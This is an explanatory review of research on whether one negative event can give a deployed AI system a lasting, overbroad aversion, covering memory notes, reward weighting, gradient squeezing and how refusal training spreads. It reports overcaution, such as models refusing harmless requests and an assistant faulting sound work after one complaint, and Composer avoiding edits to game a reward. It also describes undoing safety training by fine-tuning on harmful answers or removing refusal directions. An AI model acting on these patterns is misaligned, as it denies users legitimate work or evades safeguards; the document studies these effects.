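# Lasting Aversions from a Single Negative Event in Deployed AI

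## What it would take for one bad event to change an AI permanently

A deployed AI system, meaning one that people already use, constantly receives negative signals, such as complaints, failed tasks and the occasional press scandal. These signals can create an aversion, a learned tendency to refuse, avoid or criticise something. This is often the intended result, since an assistant that has deleted the wrong file should become more careful about deleting files. But an aversion can also be overbroad, applying where the original event gives no reason for it, and it can outlast its usefulness.

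Suppose a user tells an assistant that they failed an exam after getting feedback that left their errors uncorrected, and that they are sick of being reassured instead of corrected. The assistant can keep notes between conversations, and it writes one about being rigorous. In later conversations, it finds fault with sound work. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) simulated this with scripted users in *The Memory Trap*, and Claude Opus 4.7 went from alleging flaws in about 1% of sound arguments to about 60%.

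Cases like this are used to argue that one heavily weighted bad experience can change an AI permanently. That argument combines four separate claims: that a single event was enough, that it carried unusual weight, that its effect spread beyond the original situation, and that the effect lasted. Most of the evidence bears on only one or two of these, so it helps to know how a researcher would measure each.

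Showing that a single event was enough requires two copies of the same system that differ only in that event. This is far easier with software than with people or rats. Liang and colleagues come close with the failed exam, since each note about being rigorous comes from one conversation and the comparison is the same model without a note. Training experiments more often use hundreds or thousands of similar examples, which doesn't test whether one is enough.

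Weight is how much one negative event changes the system compared with one positive event. Some developers specify it as a number. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains Tab's training with a simplified reward, a score that training tries to raise: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. If a rejection scored −2.25 instead, the threshold would be 75%. A system that maximises reward would then stop showing suggestions with a 25% to 75% chance of being accepted, even though those suggestions would be no worse than before.

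Describing spread requires a notion of scope, the set of situations in which a lesson is warranted or is applied. Liang and colleagues write sc(H) for the situations in which an interaction history H warrants the lesson, and they count any use of the lesson outside sc(H) as overgeneralization. They designed their experiments so that the later tasks fall outside sc(H). With real users, someone has to work out where sc(H) ends, and users rarely say how far a complaint applies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single message that contains a factual correction, a length limit, a request for a kitchen analogy and a request for an unrelated poem. Every valid answer to the original task had to meet the correction and the length limit. The analogy suits some answers, and the poem request is irrelevant to the task. A system that applied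 every part of the message equally broadly would offer kitchen analogies to all users.

That leaves lasting. People use the word "irreversible" for at least three different strengths of it:

- The aversion does not fade with ordinary use. Weeks of normal requests go by, nothing further goes wrong, and the system still avoids the thing. One reason to expect this is the hot stove effect: a learner that stops trying something also stops collecting the evidence that would correct an unfair verdict.
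- The aversion resists deliberate retraining. Engineers know about it and train against it, and it survives or later comes back.
- Nobody can restore the earlier state by any means.

A change that doesn't fade may still be easy to undo. A bad memory note may sit unchanged for a year and so count as irreversible by the fading test, yet the user can delete it in a second. The standard that rules out all restoration is very hard for software to meet, because a company that kept a copy of the old model can load it. The company may refuse because going back might discard months of later improvements, but it would still be able to. Restoration is impossible only if nobody kept a copy, or if nobody can tell any longer which change to undo.

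### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. During training, a computer compares the model's output with a target on a batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to improve the result, and moves them all slightly. One such adjustment is called a gradient step, and a step that makes a given output less likely is a negative update. Because the same weights contribute to many different answers, a correction on one topic can change answers on another.

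Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, divides current training practice into three stages. The first, pre-training on large amounts of web text, produces a base model with broad knowledge but little ability to act as an assistant. The second is supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, which at this stage are good answers with the reasoning written out. In the third stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely and worse-rewarded behaviour less likely.

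In the recipe that OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, which Lambert treats as canonical, people first wrote demonstrations for the model to imitate. People then compared alternative answers, and the developers trained a second network, the reward model, on those comparisons so that it could score new answers. Finally, the developers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. A complaint entering such a pipeline affects the language model indirectly, by changing the reward model, which then scores a great many answers that the complaining user never saw.

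Developers teach refusal with the same tools. They show the model conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request, or they reward declining over complying. The model has to learn from these examples what makes a request harmful, and it can learn the wrong features. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request as if it were harmful.

The scale of training makes it less likely that a single event will change a model permanently. Lambert mentions a recent model, Beam, whose reinforcement learning alone included more than 100 million attempts. One failure among those has to be very unusual, or be weighted very heavily, to have a detectable effect.

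### Where a deployed system can keep a lesson

Training is only one way an event can affect a model. The quickest is through the current conversation. A model reads the earlier turns before it writes the next one, so a complaint can change its next reply. But as Li and colleagues point out, the change stays within that conversation unless something carries it further.

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, can carry a lesson across that gap by writing memory notes in one session and reading them in later ones. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe their own memory product, in which many agents share one store, so a lesson from one customer's case can reach agents working for others. When an agent learns only that it failed, and not what the right action was, the system lets the note record what went wrong but not assert a remedy. This is prudent,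 since the agent has no way to check a remedy, but it leaves later agents with a warning and no alternative. Such notes need not do damage. With notes from both successes and failures, the open-weights model Mistral Large solved simulated banking tasks at 1.6 times its earlier rate.

A company can also make a lesson last without changing the model's weights. After an embarrassing failure, staff can add an instruction that the model reads before every conversation, or a filter that blocks certain requests. If the rule is too broad, the people who wrote it have overgeneralized. A single event suffices more clearly here than on the other routes, because one event is enough to make a manager act.

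The weights are the hardest part of an AI system for a single event to change. Most agents run on models whose weights are fixed at deployment and which developers update rarely or never during the life of the system. Tablan and colleagues explain that retraining needs its own infrastructure, risks catastrophic forgetting (a sharp loss of earlier abilities after training on something new), and requires another round of evaluation and safety checks for every new version. A complaint therefore does not change the weights right away. The company first has to keep the record, choose it for training and release a new version, and by then the complaint is one of many training examples.

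Most providers release a named model every few months, but some companies update their models much faster. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson and colleagues say it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code at greater length. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, Cursor can release an improved Composer as often as every five hours. The reward comes from user reactions, such as whether an edit stays in the code or the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

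The Composer post gives reason to doubt that single events matter more in a system that is updated frequently. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress at all. The new version then has to pass a set of tests before release. Frequent updates shorten the time before an event can affect the weights, but the other events in the batch still dilute its effect.

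Composer did, however, pick up an aversion. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it earned no penalty for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, and a quirk in the reward kept this advantageous however often it asked. The editing rate fell steeply until staff noticed in their monitoring and changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues credit that change with stabilising the behaviour. Penalties thus taught a model in a deployed product to avoid part of its job, but the cause was an incentive that persisted across a great many interactions, and developers were able to correct it deliberately.

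### One-trial aversion and extinction in animals

The best evidence that a single bad experience can affect a learner for a long time comes from animal research. In the 1950s, John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats saccharin-flavoured water and exposed them to radiation, which makes rats ill. After a single pairing, the rats avoided the flavour for more than a month. Larger doses produced stronger aversions that took longer to fade.

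Accounts of one-trial learning often cite a later experiment, by Garcia and Robert Koelling in 1966. Rats licked a spout that gave sweetened water and also set off lights and noise. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill and gave others an electric shock. The ill rats came to avoid the taste, and the shocked rats came to avoid the lights and noise. But Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the experiment used several trials and had no control groups. Van Miller and Domjan first showed the selective effect with a single trial in 1981. In their strictest version, every conditioned rat received both an illness and a shock, on different days, and only one of the two followed the cue. Rats almost entirely avoided a taste paired with illness or a light paired with shock, but showed no sign of learning when a taste was paired with shock or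 a light with illness.

Rats, then, can learn from one event, and they link the outcome to some features of the event much more readily than to others. They may link it to the wrong one. *Classical Conditioning* retells a story about the psychologist Martin Seligman, who ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce and fell ill that night. The cause was probably flu. Even knowing this, he could no longer stand the sauce, although the filet and the company had been just as close in time to the illness. This is only an anecdote, but it contains all four parts of the claim.

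If a rat has learned that a tone precedes a shock, an experimenter can play the tone repeatedly without the shock until the fear disappears, a procedure called extinction. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviews evidence that the original learning survives extinction. The fear can return when the rat receives a shock without the tone, when it moves to a different place, or when time passes. New pairings of tone and shock can also bring the fear back, sometimes faster than the rat first learned it. In one experiment, the fear disappeared after about 20 presentations of the tone alone, but it still returned in the original chamber after 84. Other groups have seen such returns after more than 160 presentations, and they also occur with taste aversions. Bouton concludes that extinction adds new learning alongside the original, and that the surroundings determine which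 of the two the animal acts on.

For AI, this suggests testing a corrected system in new settings and after a delay, since an aversion that has vanished from the test where engineers trained it away may still be present elsewhere, though it does not show that the aversion will be there. *MemTrapBench* (2026), a set of tests for how models use memory, has a category called "Trauma", in which earlier criticism leads a model to avoid a strategy that is now correct. In one item, the history contains criticism of epinephrine, and the new patient is a child with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction for which epinephrine is the standard treatment. The benchmark uses "Trauma" only as an analogy for behaviour and does not suggest that the model has been through anything like what the rat has.

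New learning may erase old learning more easily in neural networks than in rats. The theories that Bouton argues against, in which new learning destroys old, include early neural-network models of memory. *The computational nature of memory modification* similarly criticizes the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic mathematical account of conditioning, for wrongly predicting that extinction erases what the animal learned. Such theories might still describe networks accurately. If so, engineers could overwrite an aversion in a language model more easily than an experimenter can remove one from a rat, but they could overwrite the model's useful abilities just as easily.

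## How one punished example changes a model's weights

When a gradient step is small, researchers can estimate how correcting a model on one prompt will change its answers to others. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), derives the estimate for neural networks in general and then applies it to language models.

Suppose that developers train a model on a prompt x with a target answer y, and want to know how its answers to another prompt x′ will change. Approximately,

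Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and Δ log π is the change in its logarithm. An increase of 0.69 doubles the probability, and a decrease of 0.69 halves it. The same calculation also gives the change for every other possible answer to x′. The factors on the right are as follows:

- η is the step size, a number that developers choose and usually keep far below 0.001.
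- G(x, y) is the size of the error on the training example: the probabilities that the model gives now, minus the ones that training aims for. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the target is the third, the errors are 0.60, 0.30 and −0.90.
- K(x′, x) is the similarity of the two prompts inside the model. It is high when the weight changes that alter the answers to one prompt also alter the answers to the other.
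- A(x′) depends on the model's current prediction for x′. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so an answer gains only if the push on it is stronger than the average push on all the answers, with likely answers counting for more in that average.

Training moves the weights by −η times the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A small change in the weights changes a log probability by roughly the gradient of that log probability times the change in the weights. Both gradients pass through the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and splitting them there gives the formula's A, K and G. The formula's error shrinks with the square of η, so it matters little when steps are small.

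Ren illustrates K with a network that recognises handwritten digits. After one step on a picture of a 4, the network became more likely to answer "4" when shown a 9, which looks similar. Its answers for a picture of a 0 hardly changed. After a messy early phase of training, the ranking of these similarities stayed fairly stable, so the side effects of many steps add up on the same inputs.

No factor in the formula represents the reason for a correction. Suppose a model gives a wrong dose in an answer about a child's medicine and training penalises the answer. The penalty's effect on other prompts depends on K, so it will be largest for questions that the model handles with much the same weights, whether or not they involve doses.

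Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured K while they trained models to refuse. They compared 25 toxic prompts with 25 harmless ones that only sound toxic, like "How to kill a python process". The similarity between the two groups was high throughout training, so teaching the models to refuse one group also made them more likely to refuse the other. Their training used 1,000 refusals among 20,000 ordinary examples, and no penalties. The study is therefore evidence about how training on some prompts affects responses to others, but it provides little evidence about how much one example can change a model.

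Ordinary training towards good answers can also make a model mix up answers between prompts. When Ren fine-tuned small language models on 5,000 examples, the models became steadily more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another.

### Pushing an answer down

Training punishes an answer by reversing the sign of the weight update that would reward it. This lowers the answer's probability but, unlike a reward, doesn't specify what the model should answer. Which other answers become more likely depends on the probabilities the model already assigns them.

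If training pushes down the third answer above and the step moves each logit by exactly the error, the first answer's logit rises by 0.60, the second's rises by 0.30 and the third's falls by 0.90. This step is much larger than those in real training, and the example follows Ren in simplifying the network so that only its last layer changes. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, then divided by the sum of all three products. The first answer ends at 0.71, the second at 0.26 and the third at 0.03.

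The second answer has lost probability even though it wasn't punished. Its score grew by a factor of 1.35, but the total grew by 1.54, so its share fell. Of the 11 percentage points that the first answer gained, about 7 came from the punished answer and 4 from the second answer. Ren calls this the squeezing effect. In this simplified setting, the punished answer always falls and the most likely of the other answers always rises. The less likely ones tend to fall as well.

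| Update | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Third pushed down once | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Third pushed down once, at triple weight | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| Third pushed down three times | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| First pushed down once | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Second pushed up once | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

If the second answer is correct, rewarding it directly works better than punishing the third. As the last row shows, a single positive step nearly doubles the second answer's probability, whereas each punishment of the third answer lowers it further.

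Squeezing gets worse when the punished answer was already unlikely. If the three answers instead start at probabilities of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, and training pushes the third down once, the first gains about 7 percentage points. The third had only 1 point to lose, so nearly all of that gain comes from the second.

Real complaints are usually about something the model did say, which is a milder case. When training pushes down the first answer, which is the most likely one, both of the others gain at first, but repetition turns the mild case into the bad one. After three pushes, the second answer has risen from 0.30 to 0.83, while the third, after climbing to nearly 0.13, is back at 0.10 and falling. So repeatedly punishing the most likely answer mostly promotes the second most likely. Users will see an aversion if that second answer is a refusal or a string of caveats, and another confident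 mistake if it is one.

A negative update also has no natural stopping point. In ordinary training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability. It falls to zero as that probability approaches 1, and the updates shrink along the way. Rewarding the third answer three times would raise its logit by 0.90, then 0.69, then 0.44, whereas punishing it three times lowers the logit by 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. Punishment minimises the logarithm of the answer's probability, which falls from −2.3 to −6.9 over those three steps and has no lower bound. Unless developers add a limit, training can keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model has effectively stopped giving.

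*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same rich-get-richer pattern in reinforcement learning and calls the resulting collapse onto a few answers irreversible. The arithmetic doesn't support that claim if it means that no further training could undo the collapse. After the third answer has been punished three times, the second is at 0.11, and one positive step on it raises it to 0.43. However, someone has to supply that step. A model that trains only on its own outputs can't be rewarded for an answer it no longer tries, so in that case the collapse may well not fade by itself.

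### Weight, repetition and clipping

In the influence formula, giving an example triple weight is the same as tripling η for that example. The table shows that this has slightly less effect than three separate punishments, because a single large step uses only the errors calculated before it, while repeated steps recalculate the errors each time and each update is larger than the last.

Developers usually guard against oversized steps with gradient clipping. If the gradient for a batch is longer than a fixed limit, the training program shrinks the whole gradient to that limit. For example, suppose the limit is 1 and a batch has eight examples whose gradients each have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. After averaging, each example contributes 0.125. If one example has a weight of 100, it contributes 12.5 before clipping and about 1 after, so it has eight times its normal effect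 instead of a hundred times. But clipping shrinks the other seven by the same factor, from 0.125 to 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing from them in that step.

Clipping therefore limits how far a heavily weighted complaint can move the model, but the complaint can still determine the direction. Some training methods designed for privacy clip each example's gradient separately, which would return the heavy example's contribution to 0.125. A large batch also reduces the complaint's influence. Among a million examples of ordinary weight, a complaint with a weight of 100 has about one ten-thousandth of the total weight.

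Neither kind of clipping limits the total effect of repeating an example, since every step stays within the limit. A company that copies one embarrassing failure into twenty successive batches can move the model much further than a single clipped step would. Strong enough training on one example can seriously damage a model. Some models collapse after an edit to a single fact. Researchers have also tested how training on a single refusal example affects a model's responses to other requests.

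### From one step to a whole training run

The closest experiment to punishing a single example is in *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and widens the gap between their log probabilities. The gap can widen even while both probabilities fall. Razin and colleagues trained each model on one prompt, with a single word as the chosen answer and another as the rejected one, and repeated this with ten different prompts.

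In every run, the probability of the chosen answer fell at some point, by between 0.21 and 0.96. The most striking cases had two answers with similar meanings. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. Razin and colleagues trace this to the vectors that represent words inside the model. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, and the update follows the difference between them, so much of what they share cancels out. Words whose vectors point in the remaining direction become more likely, including words with the opposite meaning.

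This experiment used a single example that included a penalty, as the argument about lasting aversions requires, but it repeated the example over many training steps and paired the penalty with a reward. It also didn't reliably produce an aversion. A penalty can even make a model less cautious. In a separate experiment with many pairs, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer certain refusals of unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

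Squeezing also appears over longer runs. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small research model, on 5,000 preference pairs. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 26.35, as intended. But the log-probability of the chosen answers also fell, by 11.90, which divides a probability by about 150,000, and that of unrelated answers fell by 27.55. The outputs the model already ranked highest gained 5.85.

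To fix this, they weakened the push on a rejected answer once it had become very unlikely. The chosen answers then gained between 1.17 and 1.30 log units, and the loss among unrelated answers shrank to between 1.42 and 3.86. The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew by about 8.5 to 8.9 instead of 14.45. This is good evidence that pushing down already unlikely answers causes much of the damage, but the change also kept the reward for chosen answers strong for longer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

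DPO's updates weaken as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that this often happens too late, since a rejected answer may add almost nothing to the loss and still produce a sizeable gradient. They trained a model that handles both images and text, and added a "cooling weight" that reduces the rejected answer's effect on the update as that answer becomes less likely. Plain DPO left the model's score on MMBench, a broad test of such models, unchanged at 84.9. Their method, which also smooths an earlier stage of training, raised it to 89.6.

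Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised in 2026), accept the squeezing result for a single negative update but object to explaining whole training runs by one step. Most training mixes punishments with rewards, and the model changes as it goes, so training may push the model in one direction at step 10 but not at step 1,000.

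To test this, they collected the answers a model gave at the end of training. For saved copies from earlier in the run, they then calculated whether the punishing part of the next update would move the model towards those final answers or away from them. In a punishment-only method designed for unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour), the punishments pushed the model towards the final answers throughout the 70 steps. With DPO, the result depended on the prompts. For prompts like the training ones, most of the push towards the final answers came from the rewards. For related prompts from another dataset, the punishments pushed the model away from the final answers early on and towards them later. In PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods, the punishments pushed the model away from the final answers throughout, which may help it keep trying alternatives.

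Punishment helped in some of these runs. When Wang and colleagues removed it from early DPO training, other models rated the resulting answers worse on average. Their objection therefore limits the squeezing effect but doesn't refute it. The one-step account should work best for a system that trains only on complaints. It is a weaker guide to a product like Cursor's Tab, which learns from both acceptances and rejections, because the balance between them can change during training.

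### What learning one odd text does to other answers

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (April 2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far the effect of a single new text spreads. They taught language models odd facts by ordinary next-word prediction. They used no penalties and no deployed system, so their results concern how a lesson from one example spreads and apply only indirectly to aversions.

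The Outlandish dataset has 1,320 short texts written by another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each ends in one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. The texts range from plain facts through tall tales and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. One describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and associates joy with the colour vermilion.

Sun and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each text. They trained a model on ordinary material in batches of eight examples, and for 20 to 40 consecutive batches they replaced one example in each batch with the odd text. Then they gave the model otherwise unrelated openings on the same theme, such as a sentence about the colour of sand. To measure spread, they divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before and averaged this ratio over the openings. They made the same comparison on the original text to check that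 the model had learned it.

After learning about joy, the model started to use vermilion for sand, polluted water and human skin. The new word often replaced an answer to which the model had given quite a high probability. The spread was much weaker, but still present, when the opening was about another theme, such as a country or a job instead of a colour.

The keyword's probability in its context before training predicted how much it would spread better than any other property measured, including the text's length and readability. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 tended to spread, while more probable ones spread very little. The pattern held across the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families.

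In one version of the experiment, the text came up only once every 20 batches, and the relation between surprise and spread was also clear after just three presentations. When the researchers taught a model two texts on different themes at once, each spread as much as it did when taught alone. These models still saw the text three times rather than once, and it made up an eighth of a small batch each time, a far larger share than a complaint would have in the training of a commercial model.

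The influence formula doesn't explain the threshold by itself. The error on the keyword is 1 minus its probability, so at the first step it is only slightly larger for a keyword that starts at 0.001 (0.999) than for one that starts at 0.1 (0.9). But the less likely keyword's probability has further to rise, so its error stays large for more steps. If this were the whole explanation, spread should increase as the model learns the text better. Sun and colleagues checked this over the first five steps and found it in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. They regard the mechanism as unknown.

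For complaints, the threshold suggests that the wording of the training example matters. An answer the model wrote itself will usually contain few words it found very unlikely, but a correction that staff write after an incident may contain many. If the company trains the model on that correction repeatedly, its unusual phrases could turn up in answers to other questions.

The researchers also put each odd text into the prompt instead of training on it. The relation between surprise and spread was then much weaker, although it remained for a few keywords, such as "electrician". A text can therefore have different side effects in a prompt than in the weights, even when the model takes in its content both ways.

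Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce the spread while the model still learned the text. The first, which they call stepping stones, rewrites the text so that the surprising word comes after an explanation. For a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion, the rewritten version first describes the banana as a bright red-orange and then names the colour, which makes "vermilion" much less surprising. In the texts that had spread most, this reduced the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama. Rephrasing the text and shuffling its sentences helped less, as did adding some consequences of the claim. The stepping-stone result is also the best evidence that surprise causes the spread, because the rewriting changed how surprising the text was but kept its content.

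The second remedy works on the weights, and Sun and colleagues found it by accident. They had expected the largest weight changes to hold what the model had learned, and keeping only the top 15% did preserve it, but it also preserved the spread. They then compared the weights before and after 20 steps, cancelled the largest 8% of the changes and kept the rest. The models still retained the text, but the spread fell by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. Cancelling only 4% had a mild effect. In PaLM 2, the procedure did not harm the model's ability to predict ordinary Wikipedia text. Sun and colleagues suspect the effect is related to clipping, which also reduces the largest changes, but they did not test this.

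## How training on refusals spreads to other requests

Refusals of different harmful requests read much alike, so a single example has the best chance of changing a model's behaviour widely if it is a refusal. In *Safety at One Shot*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found such an effect in models that had learned to refuse and then largely stopped.

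### One refusal, repeated ten times

The researchers started with five assistants whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. They undid most of that training by fine-tuning each assistant on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. Then they fine-tuned each assistant ten times on a single new example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant apologises, declines and tells the user to follow security guidelines. The table shows the share of 330 harmful test requests that each assistant answered at each stage.

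| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 96.4% | 0% |

GPT-4.1, the only commercial product among the models, received ten refusals instead of one because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples. In the open models, the results barely changed when the harmful training used 1,000 examples, or when it included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer.

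Zhang and colleagues found the example by searching a pool of 256 harmful requests from 11 categories, each paired with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned the damaged model on a candidate, then measured how far its answers to harmful requests were from the original model's and how far its answers to ordinary tasks were from those it gave before the repair. The best candidate kept both distances small.

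Choosing the refusals carefully mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals from single categories, even the least effective, about malware, cut the share of harmful requests the model answered from 95.2% to 16.4%. A refusal to give personal financial advice cut it to 15.2%, although most of the test requests were unrelated to money.

The models kept their other skills. Models that had also learned to write database queries lost at most 0.2 points on that task, and GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 86.40 to 86.38. But these tests don't measure refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so they could easily miss mild over-refusal.

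The example probably revived refusals that the models had learned before the harmful training. Each model returned to roughly its own earlier level of refusal. Mistral originally answered more harmful requests than the others, and it still did after the repair. If the example had taught refusal from scratch, the models would have been unlikely to return to their earlier levels. Zhang and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to use the same example to train a model that had never had safety training.

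Nearly all commercial assistants have had safety training, so the result is relevant to them, but only for refusals. It is weak evidence that one complaint could create an aversion with no basis in earlier training, such as one to a particular programming library.

### Why one refusal resembles hundreds

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the structure of the gradient. A network stores its weights in tables called matrices, and the gradient for each matrix is a table of the same size. Singular value decomposition splits such a table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. For refusals, the 20 largest patterns accounted for between 86% and 95% of the gradient's squared size, depending on the model. The gradient is therefore approximately low-rank, meaning that a few patterns nearly reproduce it.

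Any short example has a low-rank gradient, because each token adds at most one pattern to a matrix's gradient, so low rank alone proves little here. The overlap between the patterns from one general refusal and those from the average over the whole pool is more informative. It was between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 means that the two sets of patterns span the same directions. One refusal therefore moves the weights in much the same directions as hundreds would. But the researchers give no such figure for ordinary examples, and some of the overlap may be common to all short conversations.

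In another experiment, researchers applied the largest patterns to a damaged copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat at different strengths. Below a strength of about 0.8, the model still answered many harmful requests. Between 1.0 and 1.2, it refused them and still did its ordinary task well. Above 1.2, it began to refuse harmless requests too, and its performance on the task dropped quickly. So a correction about 50% stronger than the minimum that worked caused over-refusal. This is close to the claim that extra weight on one event makes an aversion overbroad, although the event here was an example refusal for the model to imitate, not a penalty.

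### How models represent refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found evidence that a model uses much the same internal mechanism for every refusal. As a model reads, each layer turns the text so far into a list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the activations separately for harmful and harmless requests, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in that space. Models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction from the activations, and refused harmless ones when they added it. This kind of intervention, called steering, changes the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights.

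Later work complicated this account. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 findings that whole families of directions can each control refusal and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual model. The signal that distinguished harmful from harmless requests was weak and peaked in the middle layers. The change that accompanied refusal grew towards the last layers and was almost perpendicular to that signal.

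That separation could explain why refusal training spreads. Training on a refused crime request could improve the model's recognition of crime, or it could strengthen the later step that produces refusals. The second change would affect any request that was already close to being refused, whatever its topic. In the influence formula, K would then be high between prompts that otherwise have little in common.

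Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for separate directions behind 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. The kinds included refusals of hate speech, professional advice, questions too vague to answer and requests that treat the model as a human. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

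Steering along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The researchers built a test set on which the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Under strong steering along any of these directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. For instance, when steered along the direction for human-like requests, the model stressed that it is not human. Steering this strong could hide smaller differences, but refusals of harmful and harmless requests also rose together at lower strengths.

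Joad and colleagues traced the common effect to a core set of internal features that were active in many kinds of refusal. Other features were specific to one topic or style. They also cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which models refused a substantial number of requests before any training as assistants. This fits the idea that training on refusal examples amplifies a tendency the model already has.

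The shared part also extends to refusals unrelated to harm. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared safety refusals with admissions of ignorance. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, which the model cannot know, one for a private individual's number, which it should not give, and two versions it can answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

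The two kinds of refusal differed, though. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from the activations detected admissions of ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on admissions of ignorance detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared early mechanism determines that the model will refuse, and that the last layers determine the reason.

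The order of training also mattered. When models learned safety refusals first and admissions of ignorance second, their general ability and their number of correct answers to factual questions fell substantially. The opposite order largely preserved both. A company that trains a model to refuse after a safety scandal might therefore get more "I don't know" answers, especially if it later trains the model to admit ignorance.

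A shared refusal mechanism does not explain every mistaken refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But when the researchers placed requests along that direction, the harmless ones that the model had wrongly refused fell among those it had answered, so something else probably caused those refusals.

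### From one topic to another

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, measured how far refusal spreads when a model's weights change. For each of five topics, they located the parts of the network most involved in refusing, which held less than 5% of all weights. They trained those parts in two copies of the model, one on refusals and the other on compliant answers, and added the difference between the copies to the original. The table shows how often Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, refused test requests before and after two of these edits.

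| Test requests | Original | Edited on crime | Edited on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 63.9% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Hate | 65.0% | 92.5% | 91.2% |
| Health | 10.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Legal | 30.0% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| Sexual | 70.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

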